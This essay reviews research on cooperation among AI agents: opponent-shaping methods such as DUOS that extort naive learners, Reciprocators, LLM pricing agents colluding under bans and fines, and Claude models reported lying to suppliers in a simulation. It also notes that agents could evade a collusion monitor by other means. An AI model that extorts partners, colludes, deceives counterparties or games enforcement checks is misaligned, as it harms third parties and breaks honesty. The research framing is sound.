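In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) define shaping as acting to manipulate how the other player learns, whether or not that player benefits. They trained a shaping agent called Shaper alongside naive learners in several games, and it helped its partner in one game but hurt it in another. In a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, Shaper earned 22.4 per episode and its partner 21.5, while two naive learners playing each other earned about 5.6 each. In the Coin Game, where an agent can pick up coins that belong to the other, Shaper earned 4.6 and its partner lost 3.4, while two naive learners made small gains.

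The prisoner's dilemma itself allows extortion, as Press and Dyson proved in 2012. Suppose A cooperates with these probabilities:

- 11/13 after both cooperated
- 1/2 after B defected on A
- 7/26 after A defected on B
- 0 after both defected

If B always cooperates, A cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so A averages 3.73 a round and B averages 1.91. B would get 3 a round from mutual cooperation, but 1.91 is the most it can get against this strategy, and if it always defects, it soon ends up with 1. A naive learner in B's position will therefore learn to cooperate fully with a partner that keeps exploiting it.

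Lee and colleagues' method, DUOS, shows both uses of shaping in one agent. They had a neural network search for a learning rule rather than deriving one by hand. After each match of 20 rounds, the network takes in data on the agent's experience, such as how often its partner cooperated in each situation, and uses it to update the agent's policy. The researchers adjusted the network to raise the agent's total reward over 100 matches. In the first stage of training, games against copies and games against naive learners each got 40% of the weight, and the rest went to games against partners that nearly always cooperate or nearly always defect.

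When DUOS played a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, both began by cooperating about half of the time. After 50 matches, the learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. At those rates, DUOS would earn about 4.4 points a round and the learner about 0.6, less than the 1 point it would get if both defected. When the researchers froze DUOS's policy after the first match, the learner cooperated only 14.1% of the time. So DUOS seems to have exploited the learner by changing its own policy as the learner changed.

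Two copies of DUOS, by contrast, cooperated in 99.8% of rounds by the end, and agents from different training runs also learned to cooperate with each other. This is less surprising given that, in games between copies, the researchers credited each agent with the average of the two payoffs, which is the prosocial reward with α = 0.5. This gave DUOS a reason to help copies of itself but no reason to help other agents.

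DUOS had the highest average score in a tournament of five games, though it ranked only fifth in the Stag Hunt. Once trained, it can run without access to its opponent's policy, parameters or rewards. This makes it more practical than LOLA for both good and bad purposes.

Extortion can also lead to cooperation when both sides are capable of it. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small networks that read the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half of its games against another learner and half against simple random strategies, and nobody told it which was which. The agents ended up cooperating. Weis and colleagues, who work at Google, traced this in stages:

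1. Varied partners forced an agent to work out whom it was facing and adapt during the game.
2. A second agent, trained only against that adaptable agent, learned to extort it.
3. When two extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

Agents ended up defecting if they trained only against another learner or if they received a description of their partner at the start. In both cases, they did not need to learn to adapt.

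This is encouraging because language models already adapt to what they read, so training them with varied partners might be enough. But the second stage suggests that any deployed model that adapts during a conversation may also be open to extortion by an agent that has practised against it, and extortion gives way to cooperation only when the two agents are evenly matched. The study used small networks and one game, so it's unclear how much of this applies to language models.

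Another method influences what a partner believes. According to *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026), the reward determines whether the agent uses that influence for cooperation, concealment or confusion. A developer who uses shaping to get cooperation therefore has to check what the reward favours when the partner is weak.

### Reciprocators

In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) object to shaping because, they argue, shapers cooperate with their equals but exploit agents with simpler learning rules or less computing power. They warn that this could widen the gap between those who can afford good agents and those who can't.

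Their alternative, the Reciprocator, keeps a running balance with its partner. It estimates how much each of the partner's actions raised or lowered its own expected payoff, compared with what the partner would usually do, and adds that to the balance. It also subtracts the effect of its own actions on the partner, so that it doesn't keep punishing the partner for harm it has already punished. Each time it acts, it gets a bonus equal to the balance so far times the effect of that action on the partner. For example, if the partner has helped it by 2 and it now helps the partner by 1, the bonus is 2 and the balance drops to 1. If the partner has harmed it by 2, it gets the same bonus for harming the partner by 1.

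Zhou and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma with penalties, where mutual cooperation costs each player about 1 and mutual defection about 2.

| Pair | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| M-FOS (an earlier shaping method) and a naive learner | −0.65 | −1.88 |
| Reciprocator and a naive learner | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| Reciprocator and M-FOS | −1.06 | −0.98 |

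The Reciprocator brought the naive learner almost to full cooperation and took nothing extra for itself, whereas M-FOS kept nearly all of the gain. The Reciprocator also lost only a little to M-FOS, which had trained extensively beforehand.

Reciprocators can still exploit their partners. In games where the agents learned from sampled rounds, the Reciprocator alternated between cooperating with the naive learner and exploiting it. The Reciprocator compared each action with what it had come to expect, so once the learner cooperated predictably, its cooperation no longer counted as a favour. With little left to repay, the Reciprocator began to exploit the learner. Harming the learner then made the Reciprocator's bonus negative, which pushed it back towards cooperating.

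They may also be hard to sell, because a firm comparing products would probably rank agents on their own reward. Lee and colleagues' tournament used this measure, so agents got no credit for leaving a weak partner better off. Reciprocators came first in Chicken but last in the Stag Hunt and the Coin Game, and close to last in the prisoner's dilemma.

### What the training needs and what it leaves out

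Advantage Alignment and Reciprocators both need the other agents' rewards during training. Rival firms won't usually share their profits, so a developer would have to simulate the rivals and guess what they gain from each action. If the developer gets the sign of a rival's advantage wrong, the agent learns to reward harmful behaviour and punish helpful behaviour.

Most of the tests also involve only two agents, so withdrawing cooperation hurts only the partner that defected. In a larger group, it may hurt everybody. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the Advantage Alignment formula for any number of agents, in which each agent adds up the terms for all the others.

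One good result comes from a larger group. Duque and colleagues put seven agents in a simulated orchard where apples stop growing back if the agents pick a patch bare. Five were copies of the agent under test and two were exploiters. Advantage Alignment agents averaged 1.63, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0, and no other method scored above 0.94. Agents trained on the summed reward scored 0.39. The researchers chose the best of ten training runs, so a typical run would presumably do worse.

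None of these methods gives any weight to third parties, such as customers. If two shops both keep prices high and have done well in recent rounds, Advantage Alignment makes each less likely to cut its price, because a cut would hurt the other. If one shop does cut its price, the other learns to respond in kind, which helps to sustain tacit collusion.

A developer could make the agent's reward count buyers' losses against it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that high prices earn each shop 3 and cost buyers 8, while a price war earns each shop 1 and costs buyers nothing. An agent that gives buyers' losses a weight of w values high prices at 3 − 8w and a price war at 1, so it prefers the price war when w is above 0.25. This wouldn't make the shop easy to exploit, because low prices are its best defence against a rival that undercuts. But its owner would earn 1 a round instead of 3, so they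 would have little reason to buy such an agent.

Prosocial agents are harder to protect from exploitation when hospitals compete for donor livers. An agent that cares about every patient reports its own patients' conditions honestly and loses livers to agents that exaggerate. A reciprocating agent would start exaggerating too, but this retaliation falls on third parties, because livers then go to the wrong patients. Reciprocity is therefore a poor safeguard when retaliation harms patients, unless the threat works so well that agents rarely have to carry it out.

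Nobody has shown that any of this works in a real market or hospital. In these games, each agent knows or quickly learns what every outcome is worth and meets the same partner repeatedly. A billing agent may not find out for months whether a claim succeeded, and may never learn whether the insurer denied it in retaliation or after a routine check.

### Would a firm choose such an agent?

An unconditional cooperator earns less than a greedy agent in any mix of the two, so firms that compare earnings will drop it. An Advantage Alignment agent can earn more than a greedy agent if enough other agents also use Advantage Alignment. Suppose a share x of the agents in a market use it and the rest are greedy. In Trust-and-Split, against a random partner, an Advantage Alignment agent averages 41.6x + 26.2(1 − x) and a greedy agent averages 30.0x + 27.5(1 − x), so Advantage Alignment earns more once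 x is above about 10%. In Split No-Comm, the threshold is about 2%. Above these thresholds, even a completely selfish firm would choose Advantage Alignment, so the main difficulty is getting the first few firms to adopt it.

Unconditional cooperators make this harder, because greedy agents earn more from them (50.6 a round) than Advantage Alignment agents do (44.9). If half of the agents in the market cooperate unconditionally, Advantage Alignment earns more than greed only when more than about 27% of agents use it. Developers who make their models considerate without teaching them to retaliate may therefore make exploitation more profitable for everyone else.

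These thresholds assume that agents meet at random, play repeatedly and have stopped learning. Where partners are still learning, a firm could do even better with an agent like DUOS, which cooperates with copies of itself and extorts naive learners. Under the right conditions, a firm that chooses agents by profit would favour reciprocity over simple greed, but it would have no reason to prefer a Reciprocator to an extorter. That preference would have to come from the developer's own standards or from external rules.

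### What AI companies train for

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new version of *Claude's Constitution*, the document it uses to train Claude's values. In it, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish the principals Claude acts for from others whose interests it should give weight to, such as third parties in a conversation. They also want Claude to "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with", which would include a supplier or another firm's agent. One of their reasons is that Claude is in an unusually repeated game. It deals with so many people that a lie that seems harmless in one conversation can damage trust in all the others.

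*Claude’s Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* quotes the constitution's rule that Claude should be courteous to AI agents that aren't its principals if they are courteous in return, but need not follow their instructions. This is a mild form of reciprocity, and it offers some protection against an agent that tries to take control by giving orders.

Claude doesn't always meet these aims. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 both lied to suppliers in the vending-machine simulation. Anthropic concluded in August 2026 that aligning each model individually isn't enough to produce good coordination. It called for "strong multiagent alignment", including environments that put agents under the kinds of social pressure that shaped humans. It reported how its models behave towards each other but described no training meant to improve that behaviour.

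Other training is likely to focus on teamwork. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that companies would train groups of agents to coordinate instead of relying on elaborate prompts. It pointed to job postings at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But agents in a team usually share an owner and a goal, so they have no reason to exploit each other, and this training may teach them little about dealing with a rival.

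Training an agent for one kind of partner can also cause trouble with others, as it seems to have done in the Hugging Face attack and in Claude's simulated business competition. Developers therefore have to test a model with other kinds of partner, including weaker agents it could exploit and outsiders who would pay for its cooperation.

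## Would rules and institutions do more than well-disposed agents?

One objection is that the harm comes from the incentives of firms, parties and states, which will replace or overrule prosocial agents as long as selfish ones benefit them more. A hospital would probably replace a medical coding agent that lost it money by leaving out untreated diagnoses. A shop could do the same to an agent that considers the buyers, and a campaign to one that refuses to mislead voters. On this view, the remedy is to change the rules that reward selfishness.

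Tewolde adds in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that a marketplace may contain agents from many developers, working for users with different goals. Whoever runs the marketplace can't assume that the agents all received the same moral instructions, but can set the terms on which they deal with each other.

The argument for well-disposed agents is that rules tend to arrive late and cover only conduct that somebody foresaw. California's law on shared pricing algorithms, for example, probably doesn't apply to two shops whose agents keep prices high without sharing anything. Rules also depend on agents following them when nobody is checking.

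### Published rules with automatic fines

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in a simulated market where two firms sell the same two products. Each round, the firms choose how much of each product to make, and prices fall as total output rises. They can collude by dividing the market, so that each firm makes mostly one product and has little competition in it.

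The researchers ran 90 markets under each of three regimes, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash against themselves and each other. The first regime had no rules, and the second put a written ban on collusion in every agent's prompt. In the third, a program checked public market data for signs of collusion and enforced a published list of sanctions. These began with a warning, rose to fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, and could end in suspension. Firms that went back to competing could earn credits that reduced their fines.

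| | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Rules with fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

Fines reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. The ban had almost no effect on average, and with two GPT-5 Mini agents the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. But in Keppo and colleagues' pricing game, an instruction not to collude had greatly lowered the same model's prices. A regulator therefore can't assume a ban that works in one market will work in another.

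The fall in collusion may be smaller than it looks, because the enforcement program and the collusion score relied on the same two measures: how far each firm specialised, and how far one firm dominated each product. An agent that learned to avoid fines would improve its score even if it had found another way to keep prices high. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines account for some of that. The agents also received regular notices with advice on how to return to good standing, and this advice may have caused part of the fall in collusion. The researchers had also tuned the sanctions in the same simulated market beforehand, which a real regulator can't do.

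The fines also didn't make the agents follow the rules willingly. The program issued 427 fines, nearly five per run, and warned or punished at least one agent in 81 of the 90 runs.

### Damages, warnings and a new competitor

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) reused Fish and colleagues' two-seller market and their two prompts with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The table shows the average price on a scale where 0% is the competitive price and 100% is the monopoly price.

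| | Prompt that stresses profitability | Prompt that mentions undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 57% | −17% |
| Warning that someone is monitoring the market | 24% | −4% |
| Damages that grow with the overcharge | 8% | −9% |
| A third seller with random prices | −37% | −57% |

Under the damages rule, a regulator deducted money from each seller's profit. The deduction was larger the higher prices rose above the competitive level and the longer they stayed there. A fixed fine doesn't depend on the overcharge, so a cartel that expects to pay $1 million if caught may as well charge the full monopoly price once it has decided to collude. If it has to repay twice the overcharge instead, each increase in price adds to what it owes. The economist Joseph Harrington showed in 2005 that, in his model, fixed fines alone leave a cartel's long-run price unchanged, while damages lower it.

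Nobody told the agents about the damages. They saw only that high prices earned them less, and their notes contain no clear sign that they suspected a regulator. This supports the objection, because the incentive worked even though the agents apparently did not know they were obeying a rule.

Adding a third seller had the largest effect, although that seller wasn't trying to undercut anyone and set its prices at random around the old competitive level. (The last row uses the lower competitive price for a market with three sellers.) But a regulator can't easily add a competitor, and Garra points out that pushing prices below the competitive level isn't an obvious goal. Each combination of prompt and intervention was run only seven times, and the damages rule depended on knowing the exact competitive price.

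### Five interventions in the 15-model study

Cobben and colleagues tried five interventions on six of their models, by adding a few sentences to the stories about weapons, elections and medicine.

| Intervention | What the added text told the agent |
|---|---|
| Message | The other side says it will cooperate |
| Contract | The other side has legally bound itself to cooperate |
| Penalties | Both sides have signed a contract that punishes whoever deviates |
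| Payment | The other side will pay the agent to cooperate |
| Mediator | A respected independent expert recommends cooperating |

The mediator raised the rate of best outcomes by 31 percentage points and the contract by only 3, with the other three interventions in between. In an earlier analysis with eight models, the mediator also had the largest effect and the contract the smallest, but the range was much narrower, from 13 to 18 points. The ranking of the mediator first and the contract last may therefore be more reliable than the sizes of the effects.

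It makes sense that the contract did poorly, because it bound only the other side. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent that knows its partner will cooperate still gains by defecting. In Chicken, it gains even more from knowing this, because it can drive straight when the other car has to swerve. Both contracts and messages made outcomes in Chicken worse.

The mediator's result supports the reply more than the objection. The mediator had no power and changed nobody's payoffs. It only gave advice, and the models took it. An institution like this works only if the agents are disposed to listen, and a dishonest mediator could presumably exploit that disposition.

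### What each tool needs

Tewolde and colleagues tested tools that did change the game. Six models, each told to maximise its own points, played four social dilemmas. Scores run from 0 (everyone defected) to 1 (everyone cooperated). The last column shows the score after simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common.

| Tool | Score with an even mix of models | Score after selection |
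|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation (partner's own record) | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation (also the records of past partners) | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The results in the last column address part of the worry about replacement. Selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, when the agents had no tool, but selfish selection favoured cooperation when they had one. A firm that kept whichever agent earned the most would then have ended up with a cooperative one.

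A **binding contract** transfers payoffs between agents. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose both agents agree that a lone defector pays its partner 2.5. Defecting on a cooperator now earns 2.5 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 2.5 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 from defecting back. Cooperation is then better whatever the partner does. The contract needs somebody who can verify what each agent did and collect the payment. Agents can also benefit unequally. With contracts available, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning had an average score of 1.14, above the score for full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games.

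A **mediator** in this test acted for the agents instead of advising them. Suppose it announces that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate to it, and defect for any agent that delegates alone. Delegating then earns 3 if the partner also delegates, and otherwise earns the same as defecting. Two hospitals competing for livers could use such a mediator if a common body examined both sets of patients. But the mediator must control the decision, and everyone has to trust it and know its plan in advance.

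**Reputation** works only if identities last, because otherwise a cheat can start again under a new name. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite proposals for cryptographic identities that agents can't forge and activity records that nobody can alter. Even with perfect records, the models in this test cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, and more information made things worse. Tewolde suggests that the agents lacked a shared norm for reading the records, so a different design might do better.

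**Liability** works only if a court can trace the harm to an agent and the defendant can pay. A threat of $1 million in damages won't deter a shell company with $10,000 in assets.

**Payment rules** can remove a contest. Since 2014, Maryland has set most of its hospitals' yearly revenue in advance. Under a fixed budget, recording one patient's anaemia doesn't bring in another $8,000, so a hospital has much less reason to buy software that searches for it. But the hospital now gains by treating fewer patients, so somebody has to watch for that instead. Only a government or a large insurer can change a payment rule, and the organisations that profit from the old rule will resist.

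All these tools can also help a cartel. Two shops with an enforceable contract to keep prices high would collude more reliably than two without one. Competition law makes such contracts void, but a mediator or reputation system built into a trading platform might keep prices high without a contract for a court to strike down.

### Where enforcement runs out

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for when sanctions deter a selfish agent. If p is the chance that breaking a rule leads to a sanction, S is what the sanction costs and G is the gain from breaking the rule, the agent complies when

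p × S ≥ G

If collusion earns a firm an extra 100 and the sanction costs 400, the enforcer has to catch at least one case in four.

If the agent also gives a weight w to the harm H that it does to outsiders, it complies when p × S ≥ G − wH. With a harm of 150 and a weight of 0.4, the temptation drops from 100 to 40, and catching one case in ten is enough. Even partial concern for outsiders therefore makes the rule easier to enforce. The rule in turn protects the considerate agent's job, because a ruthless rival that pays the fines no longer earns more.

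This suggests that rules should prevent more harm than agents' good dispositions do where conduct is visible and somebody can punish it, as with prices on a public website. Rules can prevent less harm in private political chats, which few people other than the voter see. In a nuclear crisis, no authority above the two states can enforce rules, and a sanction after the war would come too late. A rule can sometimes stop harm without anyone having to catch an offender. Circuit breakers do this by halting trading, but they work only where all the trading passes through an exchange.

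The experiments support the objection for markets, though less strongly than their numbers suggest, because they compared enforced rules only with a line in a prompt. None tested an agent trained to care about buyers. The experiments therefore show that institutions work better than instructions, which are the easiest and weakest way to change an agent's behaviour, but not that institutions work better than well-disposed agents.

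### Lawyers, doctors and brokers

An agent that cares about outsiders will sometimes have to disappoint its principal. Human professions have dealt with this conflict for a long time, mostly by demanding loyalty within fixed limits:

- The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to lie to outsiders about material facts, but don't usually count a bluff about the lowest settlement a client would accept. A lawyer may break a client's confidence to prevent a death.
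- Doctors keep patients' secrets but have to report certain infectious diseases, even if the patient objects.
- In many American states, a broker selling a house has to tell the buyer about serious defects that the broker knows of, even though the seller pays the commission.

None of these rules requires the professional to weigh everyone's interests equally. An agent under similar limits would have disclosed the bike's cracked frame and wouldn't have invented a rival quote, but it could still have pushed for $65. These limits are much less demanding than full prosociality, and principals would find them easier to accept.

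The limits last because they bind the whole profession. A client who wants a lawyer to lie can't just hire a more willing one, because that lawyer would also risk losing their licence. AI agents have no equivalent, so if only one developer builds in such limits, it may lose customers to others that don't. In this case, the objection is right that good conduct needs an institution to support it.

Professional limits wouldn't solve every problem, though. Two pricing agents can tacitly keep prices high without lying or hiding defects. Loyalty can also be stronger than the limits, as it may have been for the German doctors who falsified records to get livers for their own patients.

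### Who decides what is good for everyone?

An agent that serves the social good needs some definition of it. Cobben and colleagues compared three: the highest total payoff, the best result for the worse-off player, and the highest product of the two players' gains. The same outcomes were best under all three definitions in 90% of the stories, and the definitions differed only in the game of Chicken.

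This agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because the games were symmetric, and symmetry tends to make the fair outcome the efficient one too. In the bike sale, all prices from $30 to $70 are equally good under the first definition, while $50 is best under the other two. The games also left out third parties, and the hardest disagreements are often about how much third parties should count.

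A prosocial agent could easily become paternalistic. A shopping agent asked to buy cigarettes might conclude that its user, or the health system, would be better off without them. It could also become partisan. An agent that weighs the public good while helping with a campaign has to judge which policies serve the public, a question the election is supposed to settle. If it then works harder for one candidate than for another, it substitutes its developer's politics, or an accident of its training, for the voters' judgement. Because one model may serve millions of people, its bias would push in the same direction everywhere.

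Narrow duties reduce this danger. A rule against lying applies equally to both candidates, and an agent can follow it without deciding who ought to win. It also helps if an agent refuses openly rather than quietly making less effort, because a principal who knows about a refusal can object or go elsewhere.

Institutions have to make value judgments too, such as what counts as an overcharge and how large the fine should be. But citizens can vote out a legislature and challenge a regulator in court. A developer can publish the values it trains for, as Anthropic does, but the people its agents affect have no vote on them. Powerful industries sometimes write their own rules, though, and a decent agent may then behave better than the law requires.

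### When is cooperativeness a good property?

Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* avoids calling any property good or bad in itself. It lists 27 properties in five clusters:

- what motivates an agent, such as altruism, spite or patience
- how well it models itself and others
- how it communicates and makes commitments
- how it recognises, follows and enforces norms
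- how well it reasons about strategy, and how easily others can exploit it

Whether a property is desirable depends on the agent's other properties and on where people deploy the agent. Altruism in an agent that others can easily exploit mostly rewards the exploiters. An agent that can make credible promises can reach agreements that others can't, but if it is also willing to coerce, its threats become credible too. Patience sustains cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in a repeated pricing game it lets sellers keep prices high.

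The foundation argues against running more prisoner's dilemmas, partly because the results depend heavily on wording and on whether a model recognises the test. It would prefer researchers to measure one property at a time across many different tasks, and to study separately how each property affects interactions between agents. The shared-resource tests by Piatti and colleagues are an example of research on interactions, and in them models managed the resource better after considering what would happen if everybody did the same.

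This approach would make results easier to interpret, but it would take a lot of work. Its main claim is that the value of each property depends on the others, so 27 properties give 351 pairs to study, before anyone varies the setting. The foundation acknowledges that a missing or badly defined property could undermine earlier results, and it would keep running whole simulations to check its predictions. A firm or regulator choosing an agent today has reason to be suspicious of any single score for cooperativeness, because an agent with a high score might be a good choice for sharing hospital supplies but a bad one for setting the price of petrol.
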